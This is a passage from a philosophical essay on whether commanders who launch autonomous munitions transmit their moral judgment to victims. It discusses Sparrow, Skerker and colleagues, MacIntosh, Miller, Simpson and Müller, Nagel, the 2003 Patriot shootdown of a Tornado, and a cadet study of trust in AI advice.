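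Sparrow's other answer favours the defenders. He writes that at least some of the weapons that military laboratories are designing will probably have no agency, and that arguably they do transmit the intentions of those who order their use. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had argued that there may be nobody whom one could fairly blame when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. He added in 2016 that where nobody is responsible for a killing, one can hardly say that the commander acknowledged the victim's humanity. But he had come to suspect that this argument needs a richer kind of autonomy than his working definition assumes.

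The two answers are consistent because they concern different weapons. Sparrow does not say how much agency a weapon needs before it stops transmitting intention, and complexity alone is a poor guide. The software that keeps a fighter aircraft stable is extremely complex, yet the pilot still makes the same decisions. Sparrow's concession also covers only intention, which is easier to transmit than judgment. A commander who sends out the planning munition intends enemy radar crews to die, much as the cheat intends to win, but has not judged that the particular strike is worth the harm it will cause.

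Ethics & International Affairs (2026) announced that it had asked the scholars who wrote some of its most cited articles to revisit them. Sparrow's essay *Robots and Respect Revisited* appears to belong to this series. Its subtitle widens the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations, which is not evidence that he has withdrawn either answer. But the transmission claim is harder to defend for whole operations, because if software also chose which munitions to launch and where to send them, people would have decided much less before each strike.

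Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, at first disagreed with Sparrow. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), they called the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, at least in transmitting respect for the enemy. By 2020, writing with Skerker, they thought they had found such a difference.

### Rights that soldiers cede only to one another

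Skerker and colleagues first ask why soldiers on opposite sides may kill each other without wronging each other. Their answer uses two kinds of right. A *claim-right* is a right that other people treat you, or refrain from treating you, in some way. A *liberty-right* is a permission to do something. If you cede a claim-right to someone, that person gains a liberty-right to do what would otherwise have wronged you.

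Their everyday example is the police. People in a just state cede some of their rights against arrest and questioning to the police, who could not otherwise protect anyone. Tourists do the same. An officer who follows the rules therefore does not wrong an innocent suspect by arresting him, but a brutal officer does wrong him, because nobody ceded a right against brutality.

In war, both sides have people to protect. Skerker and colleagues think each soldier can therefore be understood as giving up the right not to be directly targeted by enemy soldiers, as long as those soldiers follow the norms of war. This holds whichever side has the better cause, a doctrine known as the moral equality of combatants. Soldiers do not literally sign such an agreement, and the account covers volunteers, leaving conscripts to a separate argument. Soldiers also do not give up their right to life altogether,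 since then anyone would be allowed to kill them.

Many philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants. Skerker and colleagues know this but say they need not defend the doctrine, because they want to explain why the idea of killing by robot repels people, and those who believe in the doctrine will feel the repulsion whether or not it is true. The argument can therefore explain people's feelings even if the doctrine is false, but as a reason against using the weapons, it still depends on the doctrine.

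Skerker and colleagues next argue that people can cede such rights only to beings that can bear duties. Someone who has a permission must be able to consider whether to use it. A landlord may have the right to evict a tenant who is behind on the rent, for example, but decide to wait because the tenant is seriously ill. This requires an understanding of other people's interests and of moral rules *as* moral rules. An autonomous weapon might follow the laws of war perfectly without being able to recognize that they differ in kind from the rules for sailing a small boat. It has no life of its own to value, so it cannot appreciate what its target stands to lose. In this respect, they place it below the sociopath, who at least knows that his own life matters to him.

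Soldiers therefore cannot cede their rights to the weapon. The commander also cannot pass on the permission they gave the commander, because permission to harm someone does not include permission to delegate the harm to something that could never have held that permission. Skerker and colleagues say that if the commander uses an autonomous weapon anyway, its "intermediate status" prevents the commander from counting as the one who targets the victims. The victims are wronged because they are killed by something they gave no permission to. A soldier wounded by an autonomous weapon can rationally resent the officer who sent it, though he would have no rational grounds for resenting an enemy rifleman who wounded him.

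Nearly everything in this argument is also true of a rifle, which has no duties or permissions and does not understand death. Skerker and colleagues agree that this doesn't matter, because the soldier does the targeting and has permission. The argument applies to the munition only if the munition does the targeting. Skerker and colleagues assert that it does, but in a note on Robillard they allow that a "complicated technical and philosophical discussion" would be needed to establish whether machine learning could produce genuinely autonomous decisions, and they leave that discussion to others.

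The rights-ceding argument therefore explains why it would be wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, but it does not show that the commander of the radar mission has done so. If the transmission claim is true of that mission, the commander targets the radar crew with the munition and acts on a permission that the crew did cede.

Defenders may not need the whole transmission claim to answer this argument. Skerker and colleagues say that a combatant must have the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not he exercises it. A gunner who shells an enemy position out of habit has that capacity, so he does not wrong the soldiers he hits as long as he respects the norms of war. By the same standard, a thoughtless commander could permissibly use the munition if he counted as the one doing the targeting. The right-reasons argument sets a stricter standard, because the commander must actually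 have judged that the deaths were justified.

### The accountant, the daughter and the dogs

Skerker and colleagues support the step from permission to delegation with analogies. In one, a client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. This is true because people there would learn things that she agreed to reveal only to him. If the accountant runs her figures through a spreadsheet in his office, he has sent them to nobody. The analogy counts against the munition only if the munition is more like the other firm than like the spreadsheet, which is the point in dispute.

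The client can also find out what she agreed to by reading the contract or asking, whereas the soldiers' agreement is a philosopher's model. Its terms depend on what would let both armies do their jobs while sparing everyone needless suffering. If a munition hit fewer wrong targets than a bomber crew would, soldiers on both sides might have reason to accept it. Skerker and colleagues would reply that no such benefit can make a machine capable of having duties. But the soldiers would only have to allow their human enemies to use the munition, without ceding anything to the munition itself.

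In another analogy, a business executive cannot hand over his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter, but he can use her as a messenger. Suppose he gives her a blue envelope, which accepts the other company's offer, and a red one, which rejects it. He tells her to deliver the blue one if the number on the other company's sheet of paper is below forty, and the red one otherwise. He has still made the decision, even though she has to read the number and he does not know what it will be. If he instead tells her to get the best deal she can, he has left the decision to her.

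The daughter is the same person with the same understanding of business in both versions, and only her instructions differ. Whether something acts as a messenger or a negotiator therefore depends at least partly on what its instructions leave open, and examining its inner nature will not settle the question. The munition has an advantage over the child as a messenger because it cannot get bored or act on a preference of its own.

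The army of trained dogs is the strongest comparison. Skerker and colleagues hold that an enemy would wrong soldiers by setting such an army on them, because dogs cannot see the soldiers as morally valuable or deliberate about whether to kill them. They say the same of an army of children, patients with violent hallucinations, or sociopaths who enjoy killing. A dog is a better example of intermediate agency than any weapon now in use, because it has wants and perceptions, it picks whom to bite, and nobody holds it morally responsible.

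But an army of dogs is wrong in many other ways. Dogs tear people apart and go on biting those who surrender. In the Second World War the Soviet army strapped explosives to dogs trained to run underneath enemy tanks. Each dog had to find a tank, so it took part in selecting the target. The practice was cruel to the dogs, but it is much less clear that it wronged a tank crew in a way that a shell or a mine would not have. If it didn't, then people are probably disturbed by the dog army's savagery, or by the thought of animals loose among people, and not by selection by something that bears no duties. The examples of the children and the sadists raise the same difficulty, because using children wrongs the children, and sadists are cruel.

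An airport sniffer dog is a similar case. Nobody can say exactly how the dog recognises explosives, and the officer who searches the suitcases it marks did not choose them. But the officer still decided that suitcases containing explosives should be searched. Not knowing how the dog works affects how far the officer should trust it, as with the image classifier that had learned to detect snow instead of wolves, but it doesn't mean that the dog decided what should be searched. The same is true of a munition that uses machine learning only to recognise radars. Sparrow is right that such software is hard to explain and may behave unexpectedly, but these defects don't mean that the software makes the commander's decisions.

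### Tool or agent, and three kinds of mistake

An anonymous referee argued, in a dilemma close to Robillard's, that Skerker and colleagues' objection fails however sophisticated the weapon is. If an autonomous weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is clearly not an agent, and the person who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be able to appreciate the value of life, for instance when it weighs proportionality. It is then a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it.

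They grant the point about simple weapons, and the munition in the radar mission is one, since it compares pulses with a profile and cannot weigh anything. So on their own view the commander kills the radar crew with the munition. This is a large concession, because it covers much of what armies could send after radars, ships or tanks. It also conflicts with their earlier suggestion that being a machine is enough to rule out a soldier's use of an autonomous weapon against people, because nobody cedes rights to a machine such as a toaster or a drill.

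Against the other half of the dilemma, they argue that a machine could follow the rules as well as soldiers do without being a moral agent. Combatants break the rules through three kinds of mistake:

- An *empirical* mistake is an error about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun.
- A *practical* mistake is a failure to carry out a correct decision, for example by reacting too slowly, or by missing the target through exhaustion and hitting a bystander.
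- A *moral* mistake is a wrong answer about what to do even when all the facts are known, such as giving too little weight to civilian lives.

A machine might make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it acted wrongly less often than soldiers, even though it made more moral mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers act wrongly in ten attacks out of a hundred, six times through empirical mistakes, three times through practical ones and once through a moral one. A machine that made two empirical mistakes, one practical mistake and three moral ones in the same number of attacks would act wrongly only six times.

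This is a good reply to the claim that keeping the rules takes a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues then propose that using such a machine counts as outsourcing the killing, but the distinction supports this proposal less well. Telescopic sights reduce empirical mistakes, and guidance systems reduce practical ones. A machine that excels only in these ways could be a very good tool. To show that it is a delegate, they would have to show that it makes its own decisions in carrying out the task, and a low error rate does not show this.

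The three kinds of mistake are more useful for finding out where human judgment stops. One can ask which of them the weapon could still make under a given order.

| Order to the weapon | What the weapon has to settle | Mistakes it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Attack any transmitter in the area that matches the profile | Whether a signal matches | Empirical and practical |
| If several match, attack the one nearest the aircraft's route | Which one is nearest | Empirical and practical |
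| Attack only if the gain is worth the danger to civilians | How much danger the gain is worth | Empirical, practical and moral |

The first two orders leave the weapon to determine only facts. It may get them wrong, but people decided beforehand what it should do in each case, and the engineers who set the threshold accepted a certain rate of false matches. The last order leaves open the moral question of how much danger is acceptable. If no person has settled that question and the weapon's output comes from patterns learned in training, the resulting death does not rest on anyone's judgment that it was justified.

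For this reason, we could naturally call the planning munition a delegate, although a delegate is strictly an agent and Robillard could still insist that the software only computes. Even if he is right, the transmission claim still fails for that strike, because the commander never judged the danger to the farm workers either.

Selection by itself is less damaging. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, compares two ways of stopping a small group of people in a room to save many others. One is to throw in a grenade. The other is to run around the room at superhuman speed with a sack of shrapnel, deciding who gets a fatal piece and who gets a minor wound. MacIntosh thinks the second method is worse, even if the injuries are the same, because the people are equally liable to attack and any choice among them would be arbitrary. He recommends autonomous weapons for similar cases in the open.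 But if one of the people is a psychopath and another is unlikely to harm anyone again, he prefers the second method and calls for careful individual decisions.

Not everyone will agree that an unchosen death is less bad than a chosen one. But the example does separate two senses of "selection", determining which target is hit and judging which should be. It matters enormously to the two radar crews which of them the munition finds first. If both are equally legitimate targets, and attacking either would serve the same purpose and harm civilians equally, there is no moral question about which to attack, so the commander has left out no judgment. If one radar stands beside a crowded barn, there is such a question, and someone has to answer it in advance. Otherwise the munition will attack one without anyone having judged which it should be.

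### Whether a weapon can take a subordinate's place

MacIntosh defends delegation to machines by pointing out that commanders routinely leave moral questions to their subordinates. A commander who gives life-and-death decisions to officers with their own detailed criteria for when to kill cannot say in advance who will die, how or when. The people closest to the fighting have to work out what a general strategy requires of them. MacIntosh adds that making every such decision would exhaust commanders morally, and that a machine has no conscience to injure.

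The comparison does refute the simple objection that commanders must always know whom their orders will kill, since that requirement would make most ordinary military orders wrong. MacIntosh thinks delegation has the same limits for people and machines. A commander is arguably to blame for deliberately giving authority to a soldier who is likely to commit an atrocity, or to a machine whose design makes it highly unpredictable. But a small risk of disaster may be acceptable if the expected moral gain is large enough.

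The comparison, though, counts against the transmission claim. A captain ordered to clear a valley of enemy radars has to judge whether each attack is worth the danger to the people nearby, and the commander leaves this to the captain because the captain can judge it. The commander's judgment explains why there was a mission, while the captain's explains why a particular radar was worth attacking. If a munition replaces the captain, the commander still does not know who will die, but the person whose judgment made that ignorance acceptable is gone. Skerker and colleagues can add that the captain is a bearer of duties, and that enemy soldiers cede their rights to the captain just as they do to the commander.

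MacIntosh can accept all this, because he does not think human judgment has to reach the target. He wants "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing should happen, whoever or whatever brings it about. He says people would prefer a good robot that killed only those who deserved it to a bad person who did not. He also distinguishes a machine that implements a human decision that someone must die from a machine that makes that decision itself. The transmission claim fits the first kind. For the second, he imagines a program so sophisticated that it is in effect a morally autonomous agent, which would not need the user's judgment to decide whom to kill.

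Miller's *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that any existing robot could take the captain's place. Armies consist of roles, and the people who hold them are under *institutional authority*, which means that their superiors have legitimate power over them and that both have rights and duties. A captain can understand an order as something he has a duty to obey, and can later justify his conduct to his superiors. Robots are under *causal control*, which means that people can start them, adjust them and switch them off, but robots have no duties and cannot justify their conduct. Miller concludes that robots cannot properly hold institutional roles, and that only their operators, designers and owners can be accountable for what they do.

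Robots can still work alongside people. Miller describes a person and a robot lifting a piano onto a truck, each adjusting to the other's movements. The person has the goal of getting the piano onto the truck, but the robot only has a function that somebody programmed into it. It may select means to an end that people chose. This supports the transmission claim's premise that the weapon is a tool. It also means that the chain of command ends with the person who activates the weapon, which weakens MacIntosh's comparison with subordinates.

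Miller recognizes that choosing means can also involve moral judgment. People in institutions often have to judge whether an end justifies a particular means, and they have to specify the end further as events unfold. His example is the Allied aim of winning the Second World War, which did not settle whether to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Late in the war, political leaders, with military and intelligence staff, had to decide what would count as winning and what it would justify. If a commander gives a planning munition an equally vague aim, the weapon chooses only means, but some of its choices are ones that a captain would have had to justify.

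Engineers might try to avoid this by turning the moral rules into measurements, such as by telling a robot not to fire at anyone who carries no weapon or wears no uniform. Miller thinks such substitutes will often fail because the principles of war depend on one another. Whether a risk to civilians is excessive or unnecessary, for example, depends partly on how badly the army needs the attack. A limit on civilian deaths set in advance does not reflect this unless someone has also decided how much the attack matters. Spies and terrorists also try to look like everyone else, and they can change their habits once they know which signs the machine detects. Miller accepts that measurable signs can be reliable in a conventional war where soldiers wear uniforms, and the pulses of an air-defence radar are a sign of this kind.

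## Judgment divided between designers and commanders

The pulses of an air-defence radar are a good sign of a military target, but somebody still has to decide how closely a signal must match them before the weapon attacks. In the radar mission, the engineers set this threshold years beforehand, and the commander may never have heard of it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that autonomous weapons can require people to decide on types of target at the design stage. Because many people contribute at different stages, it may be hard to say afterwards who should answer for the result.

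Even if everyone involved can be held to account, the transmission claim has a further difficulty, which is that it refers to "the judgment" people exercise when they design and activate the weapon, as though there were only one. Suppose one employee of a haulage firm knows that a crate contains fireworks, and another knows that the warehouse it is going to has a faulty heater. Together they know enough to conclude that the crate should not go there, but if they never speak, neither will conclude it. Similarly, the engineers may be right about how often the software errs, and the commander may be right that destroying a radar is worth some risk, without anyone having judged that it is worth attacking whatever passes the threshold *in this area*. The clerks in Robillard's office could fail in this way even if they filled in every form correctly. Groups such as juries do sometimes reach a joint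 judgment, but jurors discuss the same defendant with one another.

### One threshold in two places

In an invented example, an army sends enough munitions to attack everything that their software accepts as an air-defence radar. The software accepts 95 percent of such radars and wrongly accepts 2 percent of other transmitters. The first area contains 100 transmitters, of which 10 are air-defence radars. On average, the munitions attack 9.5 radars and 1.8 other transmitters, so about 16 percent of the attacks are wrong. The second area also contains 100 transmitters, but only 2 are air-defence radars. There the munitions attack an average of 1.9 radars and 1.96 other transmitters, so about 51 percent of the attacks are wrong.

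The software is the same in both areas. A commander who hears that it wrongly accepts only 2 percent of other transmitters might expect 2 percent of the attacks to be wrong, but in the second area about half are wrong.

The engineers could have chosen a stricter threshold that accepted, for example, only 80 percent of the radars but also only 0.2 percent of everything else.

| Area | Threshold | Radars attacked | Other transmitters attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
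|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 radars among 100 transmitters | Looser | 9.5 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 10 radars among 100 transmitters | Stricter | 8.0 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 2 radars among 100 transmitters | Looser | 1.9 | 1.96 | 51% |
| 2 radars among 100 transmitters | Stricter | 1.6 | 0.2 | 11% |

In the first area, the looser threshold leads to 1.5 more destroyed radars and about 1.6 more wrong attacks, or roughly one wrong attack for each extra radar. In the second, it leads to 0.3 more destroyed radars and nearly 1.8 more wrong attacks, or about six for each extra radar. Someone could reasonably accept the first exchange and be appalled by the second. The engineers chose the looser threshold without knowing the area, so they did not decide on either exchange, and nor did a commander who has never heard of the threshold.

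This weakens the transmission claim less when the munition hits a real radar. If the commander judged that killing the crew of such a radar was justified, that judgment can still reach the crew in either area. But nobody has judged whether killing them was worth the danger to everyone else who has a transmitter.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found.

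The Patriot's crew decided to fire, so the system was not working as an autonomous weapon. The board says that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew were working without their usual links to headquarters. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which it engages targets without an operator.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system picked up the Tornado. Their screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No reply came, most likely because a power fault had disabled the Tornado's transponder without its crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

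The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, no anti-radiation weapons were fired in the war at all. If so, this is an extreme case of the second area in the invented example, because with no real targets present, every attack on a supposed anti-radiation missile was bound to be a mistake, however good the software.

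The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found a similar mismatch in the system as a whole. Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. In thirty days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen somewhere.

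The Ministry of Defence summary says that the crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command reached the same conclusion. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

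The classification criteria were only one of eight contributory factors that the board identified. A working transponder would have prevented the accident, and Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the House of Commons that no single cause was to blame. But the case shows how, when judgment is divided among several people, a question can go unconsidered. Whoever set the criteria had considered what anti-radiation missiles look like around the world, and whoever wrote the rules of engagement had considered when a battery may defend itself. The crew judged that they were under attack, largely because they trusted the symbol. Nobody seems to have asked how likely it was, in this war, that an object flying like this was an enemy missile.

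The case also counts against the view that a human operator solves the problem. The Patriot's operators had a minute to think and the power not to fire. They still did not connect the two judgments, because nobody had given them what they needed to question the classification.

### The retired engineer

Skerker and colleagues discount what designers think for a different reason. In a note replying to Robillard, who holds designers responsible for the deaths their weapons cause, they say that combatants have a reciprocal moral relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with those who designed it. If designers belonged to that relationship, they too would have ceded their right not to be targeted. Soldiers threatened by an aircraft could then permissibly kill a retired engineer who helped design it thirty years earlier, which is hard to believe.

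But a retired bomber pilot is not a legitimate target either, although he once had exactly this relationship with enemy soldiers. Suppose instead that the engineer is a serving officer at an airfield who adjusts the munition's threshold every morning for the day's missions. Enemy soldiers may attack her on the same terms as anyone else in uniform. The old engineer seems to be protected because he is retired and a civilian, not because he worked on design.

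The example also confuses contributing to a judgment with being liable to attack for it. A doctor who prescribes a drug for a child relies on a table of doses drawn up by pharmacologists. Their findings are part of the doctor's judgment, even though the parents gave their consent to the doctor and have no relationship with the pharmacologists. The doctor doesn't need to understand how the pharmacologists arrived at the figures, but does need to know whether the table is for children or adults.

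The objection does rule out the simple version of the transmission claim, in which the designers judge one half of the matter, the commander judges the other half, and the weapon combines the two. If enemy soldiers have ceded their rights only to those who use the weapon, the designers' judgment cannot make up for a gap in the commander's unless the commander adopts it, as the doctor adopts the table.

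### Setting the error rate openly

Commanders can adopt an engineer's judgment without becoming engineers. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare weapons with bridges. An engineer designs a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons, an official inspects it, and the authorities publish the limit. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. Drivers don't need to know anything about concrete; they only need to know the published limit.

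Simpson and Müller use the term *tolerance level* for the reliability that a system must have. Setting it is partly a moral decision, since it means weighing the value of the system against the cost of making it safer and the harm its failures will do, and considering who will suffer that harm. The level can allow for some failures. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. For some products, a single failure does not show whether the level has been met. If an antimalarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, regulators have to look at everyone who took it, not just one patient who hallucinated.

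Simpson and Müller would divide the work on autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities would set the tolerance level and license a weapon only after thorough testing. Engineers would build the weapon to that level, and commanders would use it only in the circumstances the level was set for. Each would be to blame for failing in their own part. If they all did their parts, the weapon might still attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths. Simpson and Müller also require that the weapons expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. Similarly, a dam that might burst exposes the villagers below it to a new danger, but they still benefit if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

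This is a good answer to the worry that setting a threshold in software hides a moral choice. Officials can make that choice in public, where others can dispute it, and a commander can know what it was.

The standard is harder to apply than a bridge's weight limit, because engineers can't build to a ratio of one wrong attack for every 100 right ones without knowing where the army will use the weapon. In the invented example, the looser threshold produces about 19 wrong attacks for every 100 right ones in the first area and 103 in the second. If the standard is applied to transmitters instead of people, that threshold would meet it only where at least 68 of every 100 transmitters were air-defence radars. A limit set for this weapon would therefore have to describe the area where it is used. Simpson and Müller leave room for such a limit, since they hold commanders to the conditions behind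 the tolerance level. But a commander would have to estimate how many radars the enemy has hidden, which is harder than looking up what a truck weighs.

Still, a commander who has both error rates and a reasonable estimate of the number of radars can do the calculation and decide whether the result is acceptable. One person has then judged the whole matter, so the earlier division of labour does no further harm. Letting the commander choose the threshold would be better still, and American policy at least points in this direction. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force.

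Even a fully informed commander transmits different judgments to different victims. If the munition kills a meteorologist as one of the errors that everyone had agreed to tolerate, somebody judged that the risk of such a death was acceptable, but nobody judged that the meteorologist was someone to attack.

### What commanders can know about learned systems

The commander's calculation can be no more accurate than the error rates it uses. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a certain task, in a certain place, with a certain user. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source within their field of view, and most cannot distinguish civilian transmitters from military ones. If someone fires them into an area that contains both, they will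 "predictably misbehave", and the user is at fault. This argument is persuasive for a weapon whose targeting rule fits into one sentence, because a competent commander can work out from the rule where not to use it.

Learned classifiers have no such rule. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy report, cautions that these models, which engineers train instead of programming, can get worse without warning when conditions differ from those in the training data. A targeting model trained in one environment may be confidently wrong in another, and ARI thinks that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice. Suppose that the transmitters in the second area are of an unfamiliar make, and the software wrongly accepts 10 percent of them instead of 2. About 84 percent of the attacks will then be wrong, while a commander who uses the figures from the trials will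 expect 51 percent. The engineers can't disclose the true figure because they don't know it either, and only testing the weapon on that region's transmitters would reveal it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on how future officers treat advice from such systems. The researchers showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

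In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 percent of cases, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only cases in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of cases, but the number of cases suggests that this includes many in which they already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

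Claims about testing also affected the cadets, who changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent of the time when it was not. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response gives some support to the hope that disclosure will connect designers' judgment with commanders'. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and the cadets' extra trust, though sensible, did not help them. A commander who trusts a munition because of trials in another country may be in the same position.

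Kahn and colleagues studied students using a decision aid rather than commanders using a weapon. In the easier rounds the students could check the advice against the picture, but a commander who activates the munition at noon has no picture to check. The cadets also knew little about the technology, as only 33 of the 236 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI. Schieman expects new weapons to require more foresight and competence from the people who use them. These results suggest that training can help people meet those requirements, but not that it has yet given them the knowledge they would need.

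Commanders may not need technical knowledge. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that experienced people can apply their judgment to the system itself and come to understand it intuitively without seeing how it works inside. People come to understand animals this way. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* observes that a dog's behaviour may be easy for its owner to predict but not for a stranger. But the owner has watched the dog thousands of times. A commander who never sees what the munition's sensors detected, and who learns late or never what it hit, gets very little of that practice. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that military AI is already advancing faster than the testing practices and training that servicemembers need before they can trust it in combat. An army could provide some of this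 practice by flying the munition without its warhead over similar terrain and showing commanders every object it would have attacked.

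## Targets the decision-maker never sees or identifies

The commander of the radar mission gives the order in a room many kilometres from the farmland and never sees the three people who die at ten past one. Many people find this troubling and tend to say the problem is distance, but that word covers three different objections. The objection from ignorance is that the commander does not know who will die. The objection from indeterminacy is that at noon there may not yet be any fact about who will die, because that depends on which radar the munition comes across and who is on shift. The objection from remoteness is that people who kill from far away may judge carelessly.

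Each of these can occur without the others. A sniper may never learn the name of the officer in his sights, but he knows which man he is going to kill. Someone who leaves poisoned milk in the office fridge is a few steps from the victim, but the victim will be whoever drinks it. A drone pilot who has followed one man for three weeks from another continent knows who he is. Skerker and colleagues make a similar division, but they list the lack of a personal relationship between killer and victim instead of careless judgment. They report the objection that all these worries apply equally to long-range weapons under human control, and they look for a different problem with autonomous weapons.

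### Nagel's demand

The objections from ignorance and indeterminacy work only if there is some reason why a killer should have a particular person in mind. Sparrow finds one in Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), an essay on why some acts in war are wrong even when they would save more lives than they take.

Nagel treats hostility as a relation between persons, so something about a person must justify treating that person with hostility. If a soldier is throwing grenades at your position, you may fire a machine gun at him, but you may not distract him by firing at his wife and children nearby, even if that would stop him just as well. Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as the same crime on a larger scale.

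He admits that the underlying idea is hard to state, but his rough version is that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". It should express an attitude towards that person and not just towards the situation, and that person should be able to recognise that he is its object. Without this, an attack becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation". This can happen when the attacker is really after someone else, or feels no hostility towards anyone and is taking the easiest route to a goal.

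Nagel also tentatively suggests asking what the attacker could say to the victim. A soldier could say "It's either you or me" to an enemy soldier while bayoneting him, but no one could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

Nagel objects to nuclear and chemical weapons because they are indiscriminate, not because people use them from far away. His standard concerns which facts about the victim an attack responds to, so it doesn't require hand-to-hand fighting, even though the bayonet example makes it sound that way.

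### Whether a class of people can be the object

The commander judged a class of people, the crews of active radars in a certain area, rather than any particular member of it. Whether this can satisfy Nagel depends on what makes someone a proper object of hostility in war, which for him is the threat they pose, not their character. A conscript driving a tank towards you is a target even if he has "nothing but love in his heart", while a wicked hairdresser who supports his government's evil policies is not. A soldier who fires at the tank needs to know only what is true of every driver of an advancing enemy tank. Like the commander, the soldier relies on a judgment about a class, and then sees that this man belongs to it.

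So a judgment about a class can meet Nagel's standard, provided that the feature defining the class also justifies the attack. The crew of an active radar are searching the sky for aircraft to shoot down. The commander could say to any of them, "Your radar guides missiles at our pilots," and each would know why they were attacked. In a note, Skerker and colleagues similarly take Nagel to mean that an attacker respects people by targeting them for something they chose to do, such as becoming combatants, and not for their ethnicity or their presence in an area. They think a sophisticated autonomous weapon could draw this distinction. Their reading seems right except for the word "chose," which goes further than Nagel does, since his conscript may have had no choice.

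People can have attitudes towards someone whose identity is not yet settled. Suppose a woman puts up a notice promising a reward to whoever finds her cat. When she writes it, there is no fact about who the finder will be. The boy who brings the cat back two days later can still rightly say that she owes him the money, because he is the person the notice describes. People direct warnings and threats at unknown others in the same way.

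Nagel's standard rules out some classes of target. He distinguishes people who arm soldiers, and so contribute to the threat, from farmers who feed them, and so serve only their needs as human beings. If an army cook has brought lunch to the radar cabin, the justification the commander could offer the crew does not obviously apply to the cook, whose death may need a different one. A much wider class, such as everyone in the area after noon, would include many people whom nothing justifies attacking.

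The sign that the weapon detects also matters. Radar pulses fit Nagel's standard because sending them is part of what makes the crew dangerous. A munition that searched for the model of truck that radar crews drive might find many crews, but it would also find civilians who drive the same model.

A commander can fall short of Nagel's standard even when the class of targets is well chosen. One who thinks only about clearing a corridor on the map is, in Nagel's words, "merely using the easiest available path to some desired goal". Like the right-reasons argument, then, the standard requires someone to have considered why these people may be killed, though not to have considered them one at a time.

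### The missile officer and the mine

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and with mines and improvised bombs. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away almost certainly doesn't know the identity of anyone it will kill. Mines and improvised bombs kill whoever triggers them, so who the victims will be is still undetermined when the weapons are planted. If a relationship of respect between killer and killed is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no reason why it should be impossible with an autonomous weapon just because the victims are unknown or not yet determined.

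The missile and the mine have more in common than this suggests. Most cruise missiles fly slower than sound, so the officer's missile will take around an hour to arrive. In that time, another guard may take over. Who will die is therefore partly unsettled at launch, as it often is when armies fire at places where people come and go.

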